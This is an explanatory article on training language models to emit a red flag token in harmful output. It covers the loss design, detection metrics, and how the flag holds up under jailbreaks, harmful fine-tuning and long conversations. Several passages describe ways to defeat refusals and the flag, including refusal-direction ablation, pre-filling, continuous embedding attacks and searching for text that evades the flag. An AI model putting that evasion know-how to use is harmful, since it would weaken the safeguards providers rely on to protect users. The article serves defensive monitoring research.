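# Do models trained to flag harmful text keep flagging it in long contexts and after harmful fine-tuning?

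## What is a harm-flagging model, and what could stop it working?

A harm-flagging model is a language model fine-tuned to signal when the text it is reading or writing is harmful. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) adds one item to the model's vocabulary as the signal, called the red flag token, or flag token for short. The model learns to predict this token inside harmful answers. The company that runs the model watches for the token and removes it before the user sees the answer. Unlike a refusal, which declines the request, a flag can accompany any answer, including one that fully complies.

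Flagging is attractive because refusals break easily. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what its developers trained it to decline. The model might still flag harmful text when its refusal fails, or the flag might fail too, since both depend on the same weights. Two situations test this, very long conversations and further training on harmful material.

### How a model picks its next word, and how training changes the choice

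A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The flag token is part of the vocabulary, so it has a probability at every step, even if the software never draws it. A provider can read the flag by checking that probability.

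Supervised fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on pairs of prompts and desired answers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as adjusting the weights to raise the summed log-probability of the desired answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the answer so far. The objective is the same whatever the answers contain. A model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learns to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning pairs the same requests with compliant answers, which teaches the model to comply.

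Harmful fine-tuning can be expected to make a model flag harmful text less often, because the attacker's compliant answers contain no flag tokens. Probabilities sum to 1, so making the next token of a harmful answer more likely takes probability from the alternatives at that position, including the flag token. Measuring how much the flag token loses requires experiments.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. The LoRA method of Hu and colleagues freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them, called a module. Where a layer used a weight matrix W₀, it now uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W₀. B starts at zero, so the module has no effect until training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced what had to be stored after each round of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because the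 change is a sum, anyone who has the matrices can subtract BA to recover the original model, or add a different module in its place. An attacker's training and the flag training can both take the form of LoRA modules, so it may be possible to add the flag back after an attack.

### Refusing, flagging, and checking from outside

Refusal training makes a model less likely to write a harmful answer and more likely to decline. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this makes the model somewhat less useful and may leave it open to attacks that make an affirmative first word likely. Models usually refuse at the start of an answer, so an answer that begins with agreement is already past the point where a refusal would normally come.

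A flag barely changes the answer and can appear at any point in it, so a model can still raise one halfway through a harmful answer. Flagging also takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes its logits anyway. The drawback is that the same weights produce both the flag and the answer.

A separate classifier avoids that. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. The output classifier scores the answer for harm at each token, and the system stops the answer when the score passes a set threshold. With the improved version, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. This version also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage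 points.

When a guard model judges text word by word, it is hard to decide where in an answer the harm begins. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to label training data for this kind of model, using two checks at each token of an unsafe answer. One check samples possible continuations from that point and rates them, and the other asks a language model to judge the text so far. The first token that both checks rate as unsafe is labeled as the start of the harm. Guards that judge word by word can also act too early. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the example of a guard that cuts off an answer at the word "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses.

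A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to its logits, and forms a weighted sum of them as a harm score. It falls between a flag and an outside classifier because it is separate from the model but depends on the model's internals staying legible. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. Their full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

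When any of these detectors flags an exchange, the provider decides what to do. It can cut the answer off, show a stock refusal, send the exchange to a second check, or let it pass and log it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a working system triggered by classifiers rather than a flag token. The system may decline a request before producing any output or stop partway through, and customers can have another model take over. The customer is told that a refusal occurred and usually given a category, such as cyber or biological harm. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish these blocks from the model's own refusals. They acknowledge that benign technical work sometimes triggers the classifiers because Anthropic prioritized robustness when tuning them.

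The software that acts on a detector's flags can also fail. While paid testers were attacking an early system, Sharma and colleagues received a report of what looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was an implementation error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Four levels of access

How much an attacker can do to a flag depends on how close to the model the provider lets them come.

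In ordinary chat, the user sends and receives text. The user can word a request cleverly, repeat it many times or hide it in a very long prompt. All of this text passes through the provider's systems, and the provider sees the flag's probability at every step.

Chat with pre-filling also lets the user write the first words of the model's answer. According to Anthropic's interface documentation, the response will then "continue immediately" from the supplied text. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the feature for enforcing fixed output formats, skipping preambles and keeping a role-play character consistent. Pre-filling makes refusal harder because the user has already written the part of the answer where a refusal normally starts. A flag has an advantage here, since the provider can compute its probability over the supplied words too. Xhonneux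 and colleagues put pre-filling in what they call the grey-box setting, where users may also see the logits of ordinary tokens.

A fine-tuning service also lets customers change the model's weights, without giving them a copy. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains a modified model on them and hosts it. A flag's durability matters most in this setting, because an attacker can use the training to damage the model's flagging, while the provider can still check for any flag the retrained model produces.

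The last level is possession of the weights. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine, with no provider between them and the output. If a flag token appears in a harmful answer, they can ignore it, and the answer is just as useful to them. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore exclude this setting from their claims. They did run two attacks that require access to the weights, as a test of limits. Those results help show how firmly training has tied the flag to harmful content, but even a reliable flag would not stop someone with the weights from using a harmful answer.

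Some large providers have been closing the two middle levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that both models return an error when a request contains a pre-filled answer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires the base model. Experiments with pre-filling and fine-tuning attacks therefore matter most for other hosts, such as companies that serve openly downloadable models and offer these features.

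### Measuring a detector

A detector gives a text a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which the text counts as flagged. For a flag token, the score is the probability the model assigns to that token. Xhonneux and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 for two of their three models and 0.01 for the third, so a text can count as flagged even when the model was very unlikely to write the token.

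Suppose a provider tries a detector on 100 harmful answers and 1,000 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but cannot increase it.

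When harmful requests are rare, as they are in real traffic, even a 2% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones. This detector would catch 90 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore limit false alarms first. For several of their classifiers, they set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measure how well attackers do. The share of ordinary traffic flagged approximates the false alarm rate because nearly all such traffic is harmless. A first-stage screen can flag much more. In one of their systems, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, which is acceptable when a flag only leads to a second check.

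AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

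AUROC can stay high after an attack even if the model no longer flags any harmful text. Suppose an attack divides every score by ten. The AUROC is still 0.83 because the ranking hasn't changed. But a provider with a fixed threshold of 0.4 would catch two of the three harmful texts before the attack and none after it.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. When a model flags harmful text, an attack can obtain such an answer and still fail, because the provider sees the flag and withholds the text. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore report a defence success rate, which counts a defence as successful if the model refuses or the flag passes its threshold. This is a sensible measure of the whole system, but it includes refusals that the model would have given anyway. The flag's contribution can be seen only by comparing the rate with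 that of the same model before flag training.

### What it means for the harm concept to survive

Researchers often want to know whether a model still represents a text as harmful after an attack has stopped it from refusing. The harm concept is whatever inside the model separates harmful from harmless text, whether or not it affects the output. Saying that the harm concept survives can mean three things, and in practice some can be true while others are false.

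Survival can mean that the information is still in the activations. To test this, researchers use labelled examples to fit a new probe on the attacked model and see whether it can tell harmful text from harmless text. Models that nobody has attacked hold plenty of this information. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, a detector that reads a model's internal layers and adds only 14 million trainable parameters to a model of 4 billion. It substantially outperformed other developers' guard models, which were fine-tuned from the same underlying models and use only the last layer to classify text. This is the least demanding sense of survival. A refitted probe may be picking up topic words that any competent English-language model would encode. A provider who relied on refitting would also need fresh labelled data for each model that a customer had altered.

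Continued flagging can mean that an old detector still reads the model's information about harm correctly. Researchers test this with a frozen probe, which they fit before the attack and use unchanged afterwards. For the probe to work, the information has to stay in roughly the same place and form. For the old threshold to hold, it also has to stay on a similar scale. A provider with a probe already in service depends on these conditions whenever a customer fine-tunes the underlying model.

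It can also mean that the model still produces the flag. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a token's logit is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, so the flag token works rather like a probe built into the model's last step. But it is easier to disrupt than a separate probe, for two reasons. First, the flag's probability depends on the logits of every competing token, so it can fall even when the flag's own logit hasn't changed. Second, harmful fine-tuning directly trains the model to predict something else at each position where the flag should appear. It doesn't directly train against a probe outside the model unless the attacker knows about the probe and targets it.

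If the flag or a frozen probe still separates harmful text from harmless text, the model still contains the information needed to tell them apart. That information can remain even when both fail. A refitted probe could separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly in a model that never raises its flag again, so a high AUROC from a refitted probe is no evidence that a provider watching for the flag would have seen one.

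## How is a model trained to flag harmful text?

Training a model to flag harmful answers requires examples of harmful answers, which models with ordinary safety training mostly refuse to write. Xhonneux and colleagues disabled refusal with an ablation attack, which finds a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it at every layer and token. They then sampled 32 harmful answers to each training prompt from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The training data also included refusals to the same prompts and, as harmless material, 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers.

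Xhonneux and colleagues trained the chat versions of three small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5. Each model's vocabulary already had a few unused special tokens, so they used one as the flag. They trained LoRA modules on a single GPU in batches of 64 examples. They say they lacked the computing power to tune the method properly, so better settings may well exist.

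### The three parts of the loss

For each harmful answer, the procedure inserts the flag token at a random position and leaves the surrounding words unchanged. Training then minimises a three-term loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the intended behaviour.

The cross-entropy term makes the flag more likely. Write x for the harmful prompt, y for the harmful answer, i for the position where the flag goes in, and π for the model in training. The term is

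L_flag = − Σ log π(flag | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), summed over j from k to i

Each probability in the sum is the one the model gives the flag after reading the prompt and the first j − 1 tokens of the answer. A lower probability means a larger loss. The sum runs over every position from a minimum offset k, which exempts the first few positions of the answer, up to the insertion point. The model therefore learns to predict the flag at any of these positions.

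The other two terms limit side effects, and both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P | Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are the same. One KL term covers the part of the harmful answer that follows the flag. It compares the trained model, which has the flag in its context, with a frozen copy of the original model, which is given the same text without the flag. Keeping this term small makes the answer continue much as it would have without the flag. The last term makes the same comparison on harmless prompts and answers, where training should not change the model's predictions.

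The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = α_benign · KL_benign + α_after · KL_after + α_flag · L_flag

Each weight α sets how much its term counts, so a developer can trade stronger flagging against smaller side effects.

### A worked example

Suppose cake recipes are dangerous. The prompt is "How do I bake a cake?" and the forbidden answer is "Mix flour and eggs then bake", with each word treated as one token for simplicity. If the offset k is 2 and the random draw gives i = 4, the training text becomes "Mix flour and [flag] eggs then bake".

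The cross-entropy term looks at three places. With invented probabilities for an early and a later stage of training, and natural logarithms, it comes out like this:

| Answer so far | Flag probability, early | Cost | Flag probability, later | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Mix flour | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mix flour and | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Sum | | 11.51 | | 1.43 |

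There is no cost at the very first position, where the model has read only the prompt, because the offset exempts it.

For the word after the flag, suppose the original model, having read "Mix flour and", gives "eggs" a probability of 0.7, "milk" 0.2 and everything else together 0.1. The model in training, having read "Mix flour and [flag]", gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The KL is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.046. The flag has changed the probabilities slightly, and this term pulls them back toward the original model's.

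For the harmless term, suppose the model is answering a question about watering a fern. At some position, the original model gives the spare token a probability of 0.0001 and the model in training gives it 0.01, with the other tokens' probabilities scaled down proportionally. The KL at that position is about 0.036. If all three weights are set to 1 for simplicity, the loss at these positions early in training is about 11.6, nearly all of it from the missing flags.

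Xhonneux and colleagues introduce the harmless term to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, but the fern example shows that it also limits false alarms. The original model almost never predicts a token that was not used in its training, so any probability the trained model assigns to the flag in harmless text adds to the loss.

Flag training uses harmful answers, the same kind of data that makes models comply in harmful fine-tuning, but no term in its loss makes the harmful text more likely than it was. At "Mix flour", harmful fine-tuning would make the next word, "and", more likely. The flag loss trains the model to produce only the flag at that point, which makes "and" less likely. After the flag, the KL term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore say that a developer can add the flag on top of other safety training.

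### Choices that shape what the model learns

The random position follows a geometric distribution, which favours early positions. Suppose, for illustration, that the draw has a 10% chance of stopping at each successive position. The flag then lands within the first 20 eligible positions about 88% of the time, and beyond the first 50 about once in 200 times. Since the cross-entropy sum covers every position from the offset to the insertion point, the first eligible position is trained in every example, while the position 20 tokens later is trained in about 12% of them. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a uniform distribution, which would have spread the training across the whole answer, but they chose the geometric one, which leaves more of each answer to the KL term that protects fluency. The model therefore gets little direct training in raising the flag deep in an answer, and if it does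 so anyway, it has generalised from the opening.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried training the flag only at the position where they inserted it, but got worse results. When the flag is trained at every earlier position without an offset, however, the model learns to predict it immediately after the user's message, before any answer exists, so the prediction can only reflect the request. They found that this also raises the flag's probability in refusals, presumably because a refusal follows the same request. To address this, they used the minimum offset for Llama and Mistral but not for Phi-3.5, so Phi-3.5's flag partly reflects the prompt. This may not matter much to a provider who only wants to stop harmful exchanges, but it matters to one who wants to count how often the model writes something harmful.

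In half of the cases, the training hides the prompt and the earlier part of the answer when it computes the KL term after the flag. The model then has to predict the rest of the harmful answer with only the flag token before it. It can't recover the details, but it can learn to treat the flag as a sign of the kind of text that comes next. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted the token to carry information for the model's later writing, and they call the method generative because the flag becomes part of the text that the model reads as it continues. This only has an effect if the software generates the flag and leaves it in the context. If a provider monitors the flag's probability but never lets the token into the text, the flag serves only as a detector.

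### Setting the sensitivity

The provider can adjust the flag's sensitivity after training in two ways. One is to add a constant b, called a logit bias, to the flag's logit before the softmax. This multiplies the flag's odds by eᵇ, so a positive b makes the software draw the token more often. The other is to move the threshold, which Xhonneux and colleagues chose because it worked well and was simpler.

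For detection, adding a bias b to the flag's logit is equivalent to lowering the threshold on its probability. A flag with a probability of 0.001 reaches an even chance of being the next token when b is log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9. For a probability of 0.01, the bias is about 4.6. The threshold of 0.001 used for Llama and Phi-3.5 therefore catches the same text as a bias of 6.9 combined with a rule that the flag must be more likely than all other tokens together. Mistral's threshold is 0.01, ten times higher, so a provider would have to set the threshold separately for each model. The examples used to set it would have to be different from the ones used to measure the result.

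The low thresholds also suggest that in some harmful answers the trained models gave the flag only a small probability, well below the 0.8 it reaches in the cake example. A provider who waited for the model to write the flag could miss such answers, particularly with top-p sampling, which Xhonneux and colleagues used in one of their attacks. This method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and discards the rest, which would often include a flag with a probability of 0.01. The provider therefore has to read the flag's probability before any tokens are discarded.

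### How the flag did against ordinary jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 159 HarmBench prompts that the models had not trained on and 159 harmless prompts. Of the harmless prompts, 119 were ordinary requests from UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations, and 40 were phrased like the HarmBench prompts. Those 40 are more informative because a detector that had learned only HarmBench's style would raise false alarms on them.

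The flag models were compared with the same models before flag training and with models trained in two other ways. One was continuous adversarial training, which attacks the model during training by adjusting the numerical representations of its input tokens and teaches it to refuse despite the attack. The other always placed the flag at the first position of the answer.

Two attacks needed no access to the weights. In the pre-filling attack, the attacker started the model's answer with a sentence of agreement taken from HarmBench. In the sampling attack, the attacker requested up to 16 answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.9, which keeps some randomness in the choice of words, and stopped when HarmBench's classifier labeled an answer as compliant. The flag versions of all three models stopped nearly all of these attacks. Refusals count as successful defenses here too, but the flag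 versions did better than the original models, and Xhonneux and colleagues cite that gap as evidence that the flag appeared even where the model had not refused. The flag versions' scores on MMLU and the two parts of ARC, which test general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed.

An early version of the paper left out GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that breaks a model's refusal, because GCG couldn't break the original Llama. A July 2025 revision covers GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. In their usual form, both search for text that gets past a refusal, not for text that keeps the flag's probability low. A chat user can't see the flag but can see when the provider withholds an answer, and a patient attacker could use that to search for text that avoids the flag. Tests with standard attacks don't measure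 how well the flag would work against someone who knew about it.

Attacks that need access to the weights exposed real weaknesses. When Xhonneux and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the flag still worked on Llama but failed on Mistral and Phi-3.5. The same attack had produced the training answers, so Mistral and Phi-3.5 had learned to flag very similar text, but they failed to do so when the ablation was acting on their own activations. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the attack's many settings or differences in the models' original safety training may explain the split. Another possible explanation is that the flag in Mistral and Phi-3.5 relied on some of the same internal signal as refusal, so ablating refusal damaged the flag too. If so, the flag is more likely to survive the loss of refusal in some models than in others.

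The continuous attack adds ten artificial tokens to the input and tunes their numerical values over 70 steps, with no limit on how much the values can change. It made Mistral give coherent harmful answers despite the flag. On Llama it mostly produced garbled text, which made the result hard to interpret.

A flag fixed at the first position did as well as the randomly placed one against pre-filling, sampling and ablation attacks, and only slightly worse against the continuous attack. At the first position the model has seen only the request, so the request alone is enough to detect the harm in this test. The ordinary jailbreak results therefore can't show that the model judges what it is writing, which is the main reason to let the flag appear anywhere. Showing that would require cases where the request and the answer differ in harmfulness, such as an innocent question that leads to a dangerous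 answer.

Random placement did clearly better after harmful fine-tuning, but the two versions differed in their loss as well as in where the flag goes, and either could be the cause. Xhonneux and colleagues trained the fixed-position version with cross-entropy on the harmful answers themselves, without the KL terms used in their own method.

Xhonneux and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which responses counted as refusals. If it mistakes evasive compliance for a refusal, every model's defence rate goes up. At least some of these researchers have come to doubt such judges. Schwinn, Mofakhami, Gidel and others wrote *A Coin Flip for Safety: LLM Judges Fail to Reliably Measure Adversarial Robustness*, which appears in a list of conference papers published by Mila (2026), a research institute in Montreal. The flag doesn't need a judge, since it depends only on whether a probability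 passes the threshold. Reporting flags and refusals separately would have made better use of this advantage.

### What 159 prompts can establish

Suppose the flag caught every one of the 159 harmful prompts. The true miss rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the limit. If the flag misses a share m of all such prompts, the chance of seeing no misses in 159 independent tries is (1 − m)¹⁵⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

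m = 1 − 0.05^(1/159) ≈ 0.0187

A model with a perfect score could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 1.9%, at 95% confidence. One miss raises that limit to about 3%, and three raise it to nearly 5%. Running three models on the same prompts doesn't lower these limits, because each model has its own miss rate.

Even with a miss rate of 1.9%, an attacker can get past the flag by trying repeatedly. If each new harmful request had that chance of being missed, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 37 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one through.

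The test was too small to show that the flag is ready for real traffic, and false alarms are the bigger problem. Even if the flag had raised no false alarms on the 159 harmless prompts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.9%, about 19 times the 0.1% to which Cunningham and colleagues held several of their classifiers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a provider would need to test about 3,000 harmless texts and get no false alarms.

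These limits also assume that the test prompts are a random sample of what attackers will send. HarmBench prompts were instead written for a benchmark, and the flag models were trained on other prompts from that benchmark. Xhonneux and colleagues accept that the link between the flag and harm depends on the training data. Nobody can calculate from 159 prompts how often the flag would miss a kind of harm that HarmBench leaves out.

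### Other places to put the signal

Several groups have trained models to include a safety signal in their output, and the designs differ in when the signal appears and what it means.

Self-Guard, from Wang and colleagues, trains a model in two stages, first to tell harmful text from harmless text and then to end every answer with a tag that labels it harmful or harmless. A simple filter reads the tag. Because the tag comes last, the model can judge the entire answer, which is an advantage over any signal at the start. But the tag comes too late for a provider who streams text to the user, and an answer that hits a length limit may be cut off before the tag. Xhonneux and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues tested fixed jailbreak prompts rather than attacks that adapt to the model, and did not test fine-tuning.

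In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) describe a model that begins each answer with a token indicating whether it is about to refuse or respond. They designed the token so that a developer can change how often the model refuses by raising or lowering the token's probability, without training another model. Different users may want different refusal rates, and so may different kinds of question, such as illegal requests or questions about events after the model's training. When a jailbreak gets the model to comply, the token may correctly mark the answer as a response, so a provider monitoring the token would learn nothing about harm. Xhonneux and colleagues also distinguish signaling a refusal from flagging harm, and in their fixed-position comparison they tied the early token to harmful answers to give it a fairer chance.

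Backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model signal partway through an answer that the text has become unsafe. The model writes a reset token, the software discards everything before that token, and the model starts again with a safe reply. Some later variants remove only the text from the point where the trouble began. Like the red flag, a reset can follow a pre-filled opening, so it doesn't depend on how the answer begins. But backtracking changes what the user gets. A mistaken reset throws away a good answer, whereas a mistaken flag has no effect beyond what the provider decides to do about it. The model also has to learn to recover from harmful text as well as recognise it.

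Li and Kim (2025) train a model to classify text as safe or unsafe as a separate task alongside its normal training, in a design they call explicit safety signals. The result feeds into the model's attention and choice of words as it writes. The signal is available before the answer starts and can change during it. It is meant to steer the model towards refusing, but in principle a provider could also read it.

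| Design | What the model learns | Where the signal appears | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guard | To label its finished answer harmful or harmless | At the end | A filter blocks the answer |
| *Refusal Tokens* | To announce whether it will refuse or respond | At the start | The model does what it announced |
| Backtracking | To notice an unsafe answer and start over | Anywhere | A new, safe reply |
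| Explicit safety signals | To classify text as safe or unsafe | Before and during the answer | The model's own writing changes |
| Red flag token | To predict a flag in harmful text | Anywhere after the offset | The provider decides |

Of the five, only the red flag is designed to leave the model's answer unchanged. When a backtracking model stops resetting after an attack, it may no longer recognise harm, or it may recognise harm but no longer act on it, and its output doesn't show which. Flagging requires less of the model than resetting, so a failure to flag has fewer possible causes, though the model can still favour other words over the flag.

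### A change of emphasis between versions

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues have changed their claims about the flag. In the abstract of their 2025 workshop paper, *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*, they claim that it is robust to long contexts and supervised fine-tuning attacks. They also argue that combining the flag with a classifier reduces correlated failures, meaning that the two are less likely to miss the same text.

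The October 2025 abstract emphasises in-context reflection, in which the flag prompts the model to reconsider what it is writing, and the flag's use in other languages. It no longer mentions long contexts or fine-tuning, but dropping a claim from an abstract doesn't retract it, and authors often rewrite abstracts around newer results. The evidence on long conversations and fine-tuning comes from the earlier text, where the fine-tuning test covered only Llama, one of the three models.

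## Does the flag still appear late in a long conversation?

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models to flag harmful text using conversations with one request and one answer, where the flag mostly appeared near the start of the answer. A model trained this way might learn to use the flag only at the beginning of a conversation and miss a harmful request several turns later.

To check this, they sampled 50 harmless conversations of varying length from UltraChat and 50 harmful requests from their HarmBench test set. They put the harmful requests after the conversations and recorded the flag's log-probability as the model answered. They also ran the test with pre-filling.

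A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a value nearer zero means the flag is more likely. A probability of 0.01 becomes about −4.6, and 0.001 about −6.9. Xhonneux and colleagues reported the flag's maximum log-probability separately for the pre-filled text and the generated text, and its average over the pre-filled text and the first ten generated tokens. The maximum determines whether a text passes a threshold, while the average shows whether the flag stays likely across tokens. If the flag has a probability of 0.5 at one token and 0.00001 at nine others, the maximum is −0.7 but the average is −10.4. If it has a probability of 0.01 at all ten tokens, both are −4.6.

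Xhonneux and colleagues found no decline in the model's ability to predict the flag in longer conversations. Both measures cover only the last answer, so a longer conversation couldn't raise the maximum just by adding more tokens. In the one conversation they print, a user asks about a picket line and a climate law in California, then abruptly asks how to make a weapon. The flag's probability stayed low during the harmless answers and rose sharply in the harmful one, so at least here the model wasn't just flagging the start of every answer.

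The pre-filled runs test detection better because without pre-filling the model may refuse, and a refusal contains little to flag. The average partly covers the first 16 positions of an answer, which the minimum offset exempted from flag training for Llama and Mistral. This could lower the average, but it applies to both short and long conversations.

### How far the result reaches

The longest sequences Xhonneux and colleagues tested were about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, though they describe the result as generalisation to very long contexts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested misuse detectors for Google's Gemini models on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, about 450 times as long.

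A sample of 50 conversations is large enough to show a general decline, but it could easily miss occasional failures. If the flag failed in 2% of conversations, a sample of that size would contain no failures more than a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The earlier turns were also harmless and weren't designed to suppress the flag, so the experiment tests whether flagging generalises to later turns. It doesn't test whether flagging resists an attack such as a many-shot jailbreak, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

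Real conversations can also become harmful gradually. Kramár and colleagues built synthetic conversations that start with innocent or ambiguous security questions and escalate to explicit requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further study missed 26.25% of these conversations and 8.58% of short attacks, although its training data included escalating conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the conversations, missed 13.51% of the escalating conversations and 8.58% of the short attacks. Neither detector is a flag token, but both missed more of the escalating conversations, which suggests that an abrupt switch from small talk to a harmful request is easier to detect.

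The experiment also did not include conversations that already contained a flag. In training, the model's predictions after a flag had to match those of the original model, which almost never predicts the flag token. This teaches the model not to repeat the flag within the same answer. If the software leaves a flag in the conversation, the model might also become less likely to flag harmful text in later turns. A provider can avoid this risk by reading the flag's probability without adding the token to the text.

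### Why flagging might carry over to later turns, and why it might stop

The flag's probability at each position depends on the model's activations there, which strongly reflect the nearby text. A harmful answer contains the same words whether or not twenty harmless turns come before it, and chat models mark the start of every answer in the same way. If training has tied the flag to harmful content in the current answer, the model has little to relearn for longer conversations.

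The flag could fail to appear in longer contexts because of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Attention takes a weighted average over those tokens, with weights from a softmax that sum to 1. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token (a difference of 5 before the softmax). Together they get 60% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens, but only about 3% in a context of 100,000. Real models have many attention heads, some of which look mainly at nearby tokens, so the signal from the harmful tokens need not fade this much. But flag training on short exchanges doesn't train the model to keep that signal strong among 100,000 other tokens.

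Kramár and colleagues observed this kind of failure in one of their probes, a detector that scores a prompt by a softmax-weighted average over all its tokens. After training on short prompts, the probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. Training the same kind of probe on long prompts reduced the long misses to 1.34% but took 22 times as much compute. A developer could likewise train a flag on long conversations, but this would take more compute than Xhonneux and colleagues used on their single GPU.

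### How false alarms add up

Even if the flag detects harmful text equally well at any length, long conversations give it more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a provider flags a conversation whenever any token passes the threshold. Let p be the chance that a harmless token passes. If tokens are independent, the chance that a harmless text of n tokens raises at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

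If p = 0.00001, or one false alarm per 100,000 tokens on average, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% in a text of 2,000 tokens and 63% in a text of 100,000. At 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is practically certain.

Here p is the chance that the flag's probability passes the threshold at a harmless token. A model could give the flag a probability of 0.00001 at every harmless token and never pass a threshold of 0.001, so p would be zero. If the provider instead waited for the software to draw the flag at random, each token would have a 0.00001 chance of producing one, and the formula would apply exactly. Comparing the probability with a threshold therefore prevents false flags from a low, steady background, but not from occasional spikes.

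Splitting the same text into more or fewer conversations doesn't change the expected number of false alarms. Fifty conversations of 2,000 tokens produce one false alarm on average, and so does a single conversation of 100,000 tokens. But if a flag ends the conversation, about one in 50 users with short conversations loses a brief chat, while most users with long conversations lose hours of work.

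### When false alarms come in clusters

Tokens in a real text aren't independent. A harmless passage about poisons may raise the flag's probability for a whole sentence, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If the average run is ten tokens long, the same p produces a tenth as many runs as it would if each were one token long, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls.

The false-alarm probability p can also differ between conversations. Suppose p is 0.001 in the 1% of harmless conversations that are about sensitive subjects, and zero in the rest. The average p is still 0.00001, but at most 1% of harmless conversations can have a false alarm, however long they are.

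| Length in tokens | Independent tokens | Runs of about ten | Only 1% of conversations at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 20,000 | 18% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

All three columns have the same average rate per token, so a provider who knows only that rate can't tell which column applies. The last column is probably too optimistic for long conversations, which move between subjects and have more chances to reach a sensitive one. Also, p may rise with length if the model's activations drift from those it had in short texts. Clustering can't push the false alarm rate above n × p, but that limit is only useful if p was measured on texts of similar length.

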